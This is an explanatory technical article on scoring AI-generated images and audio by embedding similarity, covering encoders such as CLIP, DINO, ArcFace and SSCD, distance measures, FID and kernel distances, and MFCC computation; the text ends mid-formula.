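# Grading AI-generated images and audio by embedding similarity, and how such grading fails

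## How a similarity grader reaches a verdict

A similarity grader automatically scores a generated image or sound by how close it is to stored reference examples. Image, speech and music generators now produce far more material than people can review. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for automating the judgement, which is that human raters remain the gold standard but are expensive, and their ratings can't be reproduced exactly. A developer can instead have a computer compare a generated portrait with reference photos to check that it shows the right person, and a record company can have one compare a generated song with its recordings to check for copying.

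A similarity grader follows the same steps for images and sound. An encoder, which may be a fixed procedure or a trained network, turns the output into a feature vector (also called an embedding), a list of numbers often hundreds of entries long. The same encoder has already turned the reference examples into vectors, which form the reference library. The grader scores how close the output's vector is to the library and compares that score with a threshold. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* documents a version for text in which the developer supplies an input, a reference, a similarity metric and a pass threshold, and the input passes if its score meets or exceeds the threshold. Microsoft offers a plain string check for cases where only one answer is acceptable, and recommends the similarity grader where an exact match is too strict, as it nearly always is for images and sound.

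### Why pixels and waveforms make poor vectors

Digital images and recordings are already lists of numbers, so a grader could in principle skip the encoder and compare two images, or two recordings, by subtracting one list from the other.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from the corner of each of the 50,000 tiny training photographs in CIFAR-10. They then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and looked up which original lay nearest to each shifted copy. A viewer can hardly see the shift, but in the paper's examples two pixels were enough to make a different photograph the nearest one. According to *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018), small rotations and changes of lighting disrupt the comparison in a similar way, while leaving the picture's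 content almost untouched.

Sound is worse. A steady tone of 440 hertz repeats about every 2.3 milliseconds. Delay it by half that time and every peak lands where a trough was, so that the numbers in the delayed copy are the negatives of the originals, although a listener hears the same note. The standard waveform comparison is the signal-to-noise ratio, which Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GOMPSNR*, write as

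SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( energy of the reference / energy of the difference ).

For the delayed tone, the difference is twice the reference at every instant, so it has four times the reference's energy and the score is about −6 decibels. For a silent recording, the difference is the reference itself, so the score is 0 decibels. Higher scores are better, so the silent recording is graded above the delayed tone, even though the tone sounds like a perfect copy.

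Dai and colleagues trace the fault to phase, the position of each component of the sound within its cycle. If the reference has magnitude Y and the output has magnitude Ŷ in a small patch of time and frequency, their squared difference is Y² + Ŷ² − 2YŶ cos(Δθ), where Δθ is the phase difference. Even when the magnitudes are equal, the squared difference can range from 0 to 4Y² depending on phase.

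Direct comparison is still useful for some tasks. *Music Source Separation in the Waveform Domain* (2019) makes the same complaint about phase but keeps the waveform error for extracting single instruments from a finished song, because the song fixes the phase of the right answer. In contrast, countless pictures would satisfy a request for "this woman on a beach", and none of them would need to match the reference photographs pixel for pixel. Lan and colleagues warn, in work on text, that a finite set of references can penalise valid outputs simply for differing from them. The same concern applies here, and a good encoder reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) found one feature space considerably better than an alternative, and tentatively suggests that this is because the better one put less emphasis on exact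 spatial arrangement. A limited sample of pictures rarely contains one with nearly the same arrangement.

### Measuring closeness

Two measures do most of the work. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight line between the two points, and smaller means closer.

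Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, while Euclidean distance depends on them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 2. If the grader first normalises every vector, rescaling it to length 1, the two measures rank pairs the same way, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 is then the same as requiring a distance of at most about 0.245. Some work on speech reports cosine distance, usually one minus the cosine similarity, so low values mean a likely match.

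The choice of encoder matters more than the choice between these formulas. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* defines the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors, and points out that choosing a distance therefore means choosing a representation. A score can be interpreted only in relation to its encoder. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how similar real photographs of the same object or pet are to each other. The average similarity was 0.774 with a network called DINO and 0.885 with another called CLIP, so a threshold of 0.8 would fail a typical pair of real photographs with DINO and pass it with CLIP. For voices, *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) cautions that vectors from two recordings of one speaker should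 lie close together, but that how close depends on the procedure used to extract them.

### From many similarities to one score

With a single reference, the similarity is the score. With several, the grader needs a rule for combining them.

A grader with several references can take the similarity to the nearest one and ignore the rest. It can also average the similarities to the k nearest references, which makes the score less dependent on one odd example. When k covers the whole library, this is the plain average over all references. Ruiz and colleagues use that average for pictures, and *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations* uses it for voices, comparing 21 synthesised sentences with 15 natural recordings of the same speaker. The grader can instead average the reference vectors first, rescale the result to length 1, and compare the output with that single vector.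 Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) do this for faces in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* so that no single pose or lighting dominates.

These rules can give different verdicts on the same output. Suppose the references are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the output is (0.8, 0.6), and the threshold is 0.97. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. The output scores 0.80 against the first reference and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the second, so it fails under the nearest-reference rule. The average of the references is (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.894, and rescaling it to length 1 gives an anchor at about (0.894, 0.447). The output scores 0.716 + 0.268, or about 0.98, against the anchor, so it passes under the averaging rule.

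| Rule | Output (0.8, 0.6) | Exact copy of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference | 0.96, fails | 1.00, passes |
| Average of the two nearest | 0.88, fails | 0.80, fails |
| Averaged anchor | 0.98, passes | 0.89, fails |

The right-hand column shows that an exact copy of one reference fails under the anchor rule, and a copy of the other would too. This is because the two references are about 53 degrees apart, the anchor is halfway between them, and a threshold of 0.97 admits only vectors within about 14 degrees of the anchor. The nearest-reference rule accepts vectors in a narrow wedge around each reference, while the anchor rule accepts only those in a single wedge around the midpoint, where there may be no example.

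For vectors of length 1, the average similarity to all references equals the similarity to the anchor multiplied by the length of the unscaled average, here 0.984 × 0.894 = 0.88. That length measures how similar the references are to each other. It is 1 when they coincide and shrinks as they spread out. Rescaling the average to length 1 to produce the anchor discards this information. This does little harm when the references are several views of one face, since the grader is meant to check for what they have in common. If the references are two unrelated paintings, the anchor is a blend that corresponds to neither.

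### Scoring a whole collection

The rules above give a score to one output at a time, an item-level score. A set-level score compares a whole collection of outputs with a whole collection of references. The best-known is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its feature vectors and computes

‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the spreads. On features from an image network called Inception the measure goes by the name FID, and on audio features it is FAD.

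FID is only meaningful for a set of images, not for a single one. Lan and colleagues call such scores considerably coarser than item-level ones because a poor value may show that something is wrong with a generator's output as a whole but can't identify the offending images. An average of item-level scores is also one number for a collection, but the individual scores behind it show which items are worst.

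Some methods fall between the two. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's kth nearest neighbour. Together, the spheres estimate the region that real images occupy, and precision is the share of generated images inside that region. The radius acts as a threshold that is larger where real images are sparse and smaller where they are dense.

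### Required and forbidden likeness

People use similarity graders for two opposite tasks. In one, the output must resemble the reference. DreamBooth adapts an image generator to a particular dog or backpack from three to five photographs, and Ruiz and colleagues score the new pictures by their likeness to the real ones. In voice cloning, *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) lists speaker similarity, or SIM, as one of two standard automatic metrics. A network trained to recognise speakers produces a vector for the reference recording and another for the generated one, and SIM is the cosine similarity between them. For style, *VisualCloze* (2025) likewise compares each generated image with a style reference.

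In the other task, the output must not resemble the reference. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues looked for copies in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) by searching the training images of several generators for the closest match to each output. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) is about speech generators that must unlearn particular people's voices.

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false match is an output that it scores as close to a reference although the two do not resemble each other in the respect that matters. A missed match is an output that does resemble the reference in that respect but scores as distant. The harm each error causes depends on whether the task requires likeness or forbids it. If a publisher has licensed a narrator's voice for an audiobook, a false match lets through a chapter in somebody else's voice, and a missed match sends a good chapter back. If the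 narrator has refused permission and the grader's job is to keep her voice out, a false match blocks a stranger who sounds a little like her, and a missed match releases the clone. In both cases, raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. The cautious setting is therefore high when likeness is required and low when it is forbidden, so a threshold tuned for one task is a bad starting point for the other.

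People must decide which kind of similarity matters, because no formula makes that decision. Somepalli and colleagues count an image as replicated content if it contains an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor variations such as those from routine image processing. They exclude similarity of style and acknowledge that the level of similarity required is subjective. For voices, even the instructions to human raters can mix identity with other kinds of similarity. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* asked 25 listeners to rate the similarity of the speaker's voice from 1 to 5, but also told them to attend to acoustic conditions and background noise. A grader of identity would treat those two as nuisance factors, which are properties that affect the score but are irrelevant to what it is meant to measure.

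The decision rule also depends on the task. A search for copies uses the similarity to the nearest reference, because copying one protected picture is enough to cause trouble and an average over the library would hide the match. Partial copying is harder to detect. For example, an output might take a car from one photograph and a tree from another. If the vectors of the two photographs are perpendicular, the output's vector can't have a cosine above about 0.71 with both, even if it copies both objects exactly. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried splitting each feature vector into chunks, comparing the vectors chunk by chunk, and keeping the highest result.

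When a grader requires likeness and scores an output against its nearest reference, an exact copy of a reference earns the top score. *VisualCloze* notes that its style score reaches 1.0 if the model reproduces the style reference and ignores the instructions. When likeness is forbidden, the same copy is the clearest possible violation.

### Comparison with a prompt

A common safeguard against such copying is to also compare the output with the written prompt. CLIPScore does this with a network that maps images and sentences into the same feature space, then takes the cosine similarity between the image and prompt vectors. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (2025) lists it beside CLIP-I, which uses the same family of encoder but compares the generated image with source images. CLIPScore needs no reference library, so it is not a similarity grader in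 the sense used here. It can detect that a picture shows a dog on a beach, but not whether it is the intended dog, because the prompt doesn't describe that particular dog's appearance.

*BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) points out that a model that copies its training photographs gets high image-to-image scores and low prompt scores. An ordinary generator that has never seen the subject gets the reverse. The two kinds of score also have different scales. The version of DreamBooth built on Google's Imagen generator averaged 0.812 for similarity to the real photographs and 0.306 for similarity to the prompt, both measured with CLIP. The 0.306 was the highest prompt score among the systems in that comparison, so it does not mean that the pictures ignored their prompts.

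### Three uses of the score

Most published similarity scores are benchmark results. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) reports that changing how the speech generator F5-TTS produces its output raised speaker similarity from 0.664 to 0.685 on a standard English test set. This comparison uses no threshold, so no output passes or fails. Because the scores are used to rank methods, an error that affects every method equally does little damage, but an error that favours one method can reverse the ranking. A benchmark can also report the share of outputs that reach a threshold, so that a few excellent likenesses don't hide many poor ones.

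A developer can also use the score as a training reward, which shifts the generator's parameters towards outputs that score higher. The grader's blind spots then matter differently, because training can push outputs into regions of the feature space that neither the references nor ordinary outputs occupied.

The remaining use is to check outputs, before or after release, for a likeness that a customer has paid for or that the law or a contract forbids. Because someone has to decide about each picture or recording, the check needs a score for each item and a threshold fixed in advance. Theis and colleagues described how a model that stores its training images and returns them slightly shifted would pass a copying test based on nearest neighbours in raw pixels.

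## How images become feature vectors

An image encoder is a neural network, usually a convolutional network or a vision transformer, that developers train on a task such as naming the object in a photograph. To do this task, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and a similarity grader uses a few hundred or a few thousand of them as the feature vector.

### Inside a convolutional network

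A convolutional network (CNN) runs small filters over an image's grid of pixels. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. For example, a filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right gives 0 on a patch of uniform brightness. Where a dark area of brightness 10 on the left meets a bright area of 200 on the right, it gives 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. The grid of results is called a feature map, and it records where this kind of edge occurs.

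A layer applies many filters and produces a stack of feature maps, also called channels. Most networks then set negative values to zero. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures. Later layers respond to still larger patterns. The network also shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Training adjusts the filters' weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task.

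A common CNN called ResNet-50 turns a picture 224 pixels wide and high into 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers. A final pooling step then reduces each map to one number, which leaves a vector of 2,048 numbers. In a classifier, one more layer turns that vector into a score for each class. A similarity grader usually drops this layer and keeps the vector.

Pooling can take the average of each map or its maximum. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, use a compromise called generalised mean pooling,

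(average of xᵖ)^(1/p),

which equals the average when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. They set p to 3. Suppose one channel reaches 8 at one of four positions and 0 elsewhere, and another has the value 2 at all four. Averaging gives 2 for both. With p = 3 the results are about 5.0 and 2, so a small, strong detail counts for more.

Pooling discards position. In a map with only two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for stripes and one for spots, a zebra on the left and a leopard on the right give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the animals swaps the vectors, but the average is (0.5, 0.5) either way. Pooling can also discard information about which properties belong together. With one channel for red and one for round, a red ball beside a grey box has the same average as a grey ball beside a red box. Some of this information survives, because each position in a late layer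 covers a large area of the picture, and a channel can respond to the arrangement within that area or to red balls in particular. One benefit of pooling is that moving a photograph by two pixels, which was enough to change its nearest neighbour in raw pixels, hardly alters the averages.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. The patches are often 16 pixels wide, and the network turns each into a vector. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others in proportions that depend on their contents. After the last layer, the class token can serve as the feature vector. With 16-pixel patches, a picture 224 pixels square has 196 patches,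 and the small version of the network produces a feature vector of 384 numbers.

### What each training task makes similar

Two encoders with the same architecture can disagree about which pictures are alike, because their training tasks reward different things.

| Encoder | Training task | Trained to keep | Trained to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Name the object in a photograph | Class of object | Which individual of the class it is |
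| ArcFace | Say whose face it is | Identity | Pose and age |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | What captions mention | What captions leave out |
| DINO, DINOv2 | Give the same output for altered views of a picture | Content that the views share | Framing, colour shifts, blur |
| SSCD | Recognise edited copies | The particular source image | Cropping, added text, compression |

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the Inception family of CNNs and tested it on the ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs. Most published FID scores use Inception-v3, from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). *Rethinking FID* describes its training data as about a million images, each with one prominent object, in 1,000 classes. A single linear layer must assign the class from the network's 2,048-number vector, so training moves photographs of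 two different pugs to the same side of every boundary between classes. Training doesn't reward the network for recording which pug is in the photograph or what is behind it, but it doesn't require the network to remove those details either, so they can remain in the vector.

*ArcFace.* Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, also train a classifier, but each class is a person. Their main training set has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. Software first finds five points on the face and produces an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so most of the clothing and background never reaches the network. The network assigns each person a direction in feature space, and the loss for one photograph is

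−log [ exp(s cos(θ + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ],

where θ is the angle between the photograph's vector and the right person's direction, the θⱼ are the angles to everyone else's, s is 64 and m is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the task harder than it needs to be. A photograph 30 degrees from the right direction counts as if it were about 59 degrees away, which lowers its cosine from 0.87 to 0.52, and another person's direction must be further off than that for the right answer to win. Photographs of one person in profile, from the front, young and old all have to end up in a narrow cone. Deng and colleagues wanted the margin because ordinary classification separates the people in the training set but is less reliable for strangers. After training they discard the layer of personal directions and keep a 512-number vector, which the network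 can compute for any face.

*CLIP.* Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder process a batch of N pairs, and the system computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ],

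where sᵢₖ is the cosine between image i and text k, and τ is a temperature that controls how much small differences matter. A mirror-image term does the same for each text. With N = 32,768, a batch contains over a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Two photographs that would attract the same caption are pulled towards the same point. Apart from resizing, the only alteration to the images is a random crop, so CLIP's indifference to a detail comes mostly from what people leave out when they write about pictures.

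The formula also explains why CLIP similarities have no natural scale. Adding 0.2 to every cosine in a row multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. Radford and colleagues learn the temperature during training but cap 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's has about 148 times its weight, so a correct match can be a confident one even at a cosine of 0.30.

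Caron and colleagues trained the DINO encoder on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They took two large crops and several small ones from each photograph and altered them with colour shifts, blur and solarisation, which inverts the bright tones. A student network processed every crop, while a teacher network processed only the large ones. The loss fell when the student's output for one crop matched the teacher's output for another, so a crop that showed only a dog's ear had to produce much the same output as one that showed most of the dog. The teacher's weights were a slow running average of the student's.

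A network that gave the same output for every picture would satisfy this requirement. To prevent that, Caron and colleagues subtract a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no single entry dominates, then sharpen the result so that the outputs don't become uniform.

*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls DINOv2 the direct successor to DINO. Like DINO, it learns without labels, but from a larger and more varied collection of images. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters and used it to train smaller ones. They report that the smaller models surpass OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on most of their tests of whole images and of individual pixels.

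*SSCD.* Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. Two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower are not copies, however alike they look, but a screenshot of one of them with an emoji on top is. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with a second altered version of the image in place of the caption. The alterations include flips, crops, greyscale, strong blur, rotation, added text and emoji, JPEG compression, and blends of two images that imitate partial copying. A further term in the loss,

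−(1/N) Σᵢ log minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖,

pushes each vector zᵢ away from its nearest neighbour among the vectors of other source images. When Pizzi and colleagues gave this term more weight in a preliminary experiment, copy detection improved and ImageNet classification got worse. Good classification needs different photographs of one kind of thing to lie together, and good copy detection needs them apart.

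Spreading the vectors out also makes a single threshold work better, because distances in different parts of the space become more comparable. Pizzi and colleagues add an optional correction that lowers an image's similarity scores by part of its average similarity to its closest matches in a background collection. An image that closely resembles background images then needs a higher raw score to count as a match. The correction consistently improved their results, but they warn that with it, the system may miss copies of images that resemble the background collection.

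*MONET* (2026), which describes a large training set for image generators, used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from the set. SSCD found 5.22 million that a simpler fingerprint had missed, including flipped, heavily cropped and watermarked versions. It also produced false matches among images built on the same template. Those matches might be correct for a different purpose, such as helping the owner of a template find every image that uses it.

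### Why DreamBooth preferred DINO to CLIP

Ruiz and colleagues scored DreamBooth's pictures of a particular dog or clock with both CLIP and DINO. They preferred the DINO score because they needed to tell the right individual from another of its kind. They give the example of two different yellow clocks. The same description fits both, so CLIP's training does little to separate them. Training on class labels does even less, because both belong to the class "clock". DINO's training uses neither captions nor labels, so it never treats two clocks as the same thing.

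That argument is sound as far as it goes, but Ruiz and colleagues also claim that DINO's objective encourages the network to distinguish unique features, which is less clear. DINO's loss compares views of the same picture and, unlike SSCD's, has no term that pushes different pictures apart. DINO vectors also group by class, even though DINO is trained without labels. When Caron and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by a vote among the nearest stored vectors, the small DINO network, which DreamBooth uses, got 74.5% right.

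Ruiz and colleagues provide more direct evidence, from a measurement they made for another purpose. For 15 subjects, they compared real photographs of the subject with generated pictures. Pictures of the requested subject had an average DINO similarity of 0.684 to the photographs, while pictures of random members of the same class had 0.493. So DINO does separate individuals on average. The 0.493 may be too high for truly unrelated individuals, because training a model on photographs of one dog can make every dog it draws look a little like that one. No matching figures exist for CLIP, so the comparison can't show that DINO separates individuals better than CLIP does.

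DINO separated two image-generation methods more clearly than CLIP did. DreamBooth scored 0.668 with DINO, while Textual Inversion, a rival method built on the same generator, scored 0.569. With CLIP, the scores were 0.803 and 0.780. The gap is smaller with CLIP partly because its scores all lie closer together. But real photographs scored 0.774 with DINO and 0.885 with CLIP, so DreamBooth still covers more of the distance from Textual Inversion to real photographs on DINO's scale (about 48%) than on CLIP's (about 22%). Most users in the same paper also preferred DreamBooth.

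DINO has nuisance factors of its own. It is trained to discount colour shifts, while captions often mention colour, so a clock of the right shape in the wrong colour could in principle do better with DINO than with CLIP. Ruiz and colleagues show this kind of mistake in a backpack that changes colour with its surroundings, though they don't report how either encoder scored it. Pose is another nuisance factor. *InstructBooth* (2023) found that DINO gave its highest scores to subjects that looked copied and pasted from the reference, and lower scores to the same subject in a new pose. When the subject was a teddy bear playing tennis, a DreamBooth bear with three legs outscored better likenesses in more active poses. That example has only seven images per method, and the developers of a competing method deliberately chose the DreamBooth images for their flaws. Sensitivity to pose would nevertheless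 fit what DINO vectors contain. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) notes that DINO's features capture scene layout and object boundaries much more clearly than those of a similar network trained on labels.

### LPIPS compares maps instead of vectors

All the encoders above give one vector per picture. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two pictures while their features are still laid out as maps. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

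d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(i, j) − y₀ₗ(i, j)) ‖².

Both pictures go through the same network, such as the CNN VGG, and the calculation uses the feature maps from several layers l. At each position (i, j) in a layer, the values of all the channels form a vector, which the calculation rescales to length 1 to give yₗ(i, j) for one picture and y₀ₗ(i, j) for the other. The calculation subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight in wₗ (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and adds up the squares. It then averages over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions and sums over the layers. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) restates the result as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps.

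With VGG, LPIPS has 1,472 weights, one for each channel in five layers. In the simplest version, Zhang and colleagues keep the network fixed and fit only these weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. If every weight is 1, each position contributes 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two images' feature vectors at that position, so LPIPS compares the images by cosine similarity at each position.

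When the zebra and the leopard change places, the pooled vectors are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. LPIPS with weights of 1 instead compares (1, 0) with (0, 1) at both positions and gives a distance of 2, the largest possible for features that are never negative. This sensitivity to position is useful when the output should line up with the reference. *AEROBLADE* (2024), for example, detects generated images by using LPIPS to compare each image with a reconstruction of it. But if the request is to show a known dog in a new place, LPIPS would penalise correct answers. Ruiz and colleagues accordingly used LPIPS to measure how much DreamBooth's pictures of one subject varied, and used DINO and CLIP to measure likeness.

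### Deriving the Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance between references and outputs measures how far one cloud of feature vectors would have to move to become the other. Each way of pairing reference vectors x with output vectors y that uses up both clouds gives an average value of ‖x − y‖², and the squared Fréchet distance is the smallest such average.

To find it, write each vector as the mean of its cloud plus a deviation from that mean. The average squared distance then becomes

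‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ) + Tr(Σ′) − 2 Tr(C),

where μ and Σ are again the mean and covariance of each cloud, and C is the covariance between paired vectors. Only C depends on the pairing, so the best pairing makes Tr(C) as large as possible. If both clouds follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the largest possible value is Tr((ΣΣ′)^½), and the result is

d² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

With one feature, the covariance of paired values can't exceed σσ′, the product of their standard deviations. This bound gives the short form (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)².

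Suppose the references have feature values 8 and 12, and the outputs have 9 and 17. The means are 10 and 13, the standard deviations are 2 and 4, and the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13. Comparing the average squared difference for both pairings confirms this result. Matching 8 with 9 and 12 with 17 gives (1 + 25)/2 = 13, while the other pairing gives (81 + 9)/2 = 45. The formula is exact here, even though two values don't form a bell curve, because the outputs are a shifted and stretched copy of the references.

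When clouds of feature vectors are not Gaussian, the formula generally gives only a lower limit on the true distance between them. Jayasumana and colleagues built distributions that moved visibly apart while the formula's result stayed at zero.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, which is lower when the feature vectors of two image sets have more similar means and covariances. With Inception vectors, each set's covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million entries, which must be estimated from the available images.

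### Kernel distances

A kernel distance compares the two clouds without assuming that either is Gaussian. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, and computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for an average, x and x′ are two independent reference vectors, and y and y′ two independent outputs. If the clouds agree, a reference is as similar to an output, on average, as to another reference, and the terms cancel.

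The kernel determines which differences count. The plain product k(x, y) = xy gives μ² + μ′² − 2μμ′, the squared gap between the means. For the references 8 and 12 and the outputs 9 and 17 that is 9, and the difference in spread disappears. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses Inception vectors. The usual kernel, as *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) writes it, is

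k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features. The cube makes KID sensitive to means, spreads and lopsidedness, but to nothing beyond the third moment, the average of products of three feature values. *Rethinking FID* proposes CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP and uses a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a width that the user chooses. For this kernel, as *M3-Score* (2026) notes, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The name "Gaussian" describes the shape of the kernel and implies nothing about the shape of the data.

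The two kernels can give different distances for the same data. Suppose half the references are −1 and half are +1, while three quarters of the outputs are 0, one eighth are −2 and one eighth are +2. Both sets have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so the cubic kernel and the Fréchet formula both give a distance of exactly 0. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives about 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.15.

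In practice, the averages leave out comparisons of a vector with itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, but it also means the estimate can fall slightly below zero when the sets are very similar. The calculation compares every pair of vectors, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images, as *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) points out.

A Gaussian kernel also needs a suitable width, which depends on the scale of the vectors. Jayasumana and colleagues fix σ at 10 and report that other choices did not significantly change the trends they observed. *M3-Score*, which evaluates generated medical scans, derives the width from the median distance between the vectors in the sample and averages over several widths. On vectors of length 1, the squared distance can't exceed 4, so a kernel with σ = 10 stays between about 0.98 and 1. It is then almost linear in the squared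 distance, so the score mostly reflects the gap between the two means.

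## How audio becomes feature vectors

Audio encoders cut a recording into short pieces and compute a vector for each piece. They do this because recordings differ in length, and a developer can't resize them all to one length as with pictures. Squeezing a ten-second sentence into two seconds would change how it sounds. A grader can compare two recordings piece by piece, or combine each recording's vectors into one and compare the results. The best-known fixed procedure for computing the vectors produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Newer encoders are trained networks, though many start with the first few steps of the MFCC procedure.

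### Computing MFCCs

MFCCs come from speech recognition. An early study of them, *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences* (1980), compared several ways of representing sound in a system that had to recognise many similar-sounding one-syllable words. It therefore emphasised keeping the information that distinguishes similar words.

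In *Speech Signal Analysis*, Shimodaira and Bell (2021) give the steps they teach students at Edinburgh. For speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second, using 20 filters, the steps shrink each short stretch of sound as follows.

| Step | Numbers left | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut out a 25-millisecond frame | 400 | Nothing yet |
| Compute the power spectrum | 257 | Phase |
| Apply the mel filter bank | 20 | Fine detail in frequency, especially at the top |
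| Take logarithms | 20 | Nothing |
| Apply the cosine transform and keep 12 coefficients | 12 | Most pitch detail, overall loudness |

A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap and a second of speech gives about 100 of them. Speech changes constantly, but the procedure treats it as steady within a frame. Longer frames would separate close frequencies better but blur quick changes. The procedure usually boosts the high frequencies beforehand, because voiced speech has most of its energy at low frequencies. It also fades each frame in and out to avoid a discontinuity at each edge.

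A Fourier transform then breaks the frame into frequencies, giving a magnitude and a phase for each frequency k. The power spectrum |X[k]|² keeps only the square of the magnitude. A tone and its delayed copy have the same power spectrum, so the delayed tone no longer scores below silence, as it did when a grader compared raw waveforms. Shimodaira and Bell call phase unimportant for speech recognition but add that not everyone agrees.

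The next step groups frequencies roughly as hearing does. Listeners notice a change of 100 hertz between low tones far more easily than between high ones, and the mel scale allows for this by converting a frequency f in hertz to

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700).

Going from 100 to 200 hertz adds about 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 adds about 20. Each filter is a triangle of weights Wₘ[k] over neighbouring frequencies, and its output is the weighted sum of their power,

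Y[m] = Σₖ Wₘ[k] |X[k]|².

The triangles' centres are evenly spaced in mels. With 20 filters between 0 and 8,000 hertz, the centres are about 100 hertz apart at the bottom and nearly 900 at the top.

Taking the logarithm of each filter's output compresses the range between loud and quiet, again roughly as hearing does. The filters have to come first because the power at a single frequency can be almost zero, and its logarithm is then a huge negative number that could swamp the rest. Aalto University's textbook chapter *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)* explains that averaging over a band of frequencies beforehand prevents this.

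Finally, the cosine transform describes the shape of the M log outputs as a mixture of waves:

c[n] = Σₘ log(Y[m]) cos(n(m + 0.5)π/M), with m running from 0 to M − 1.

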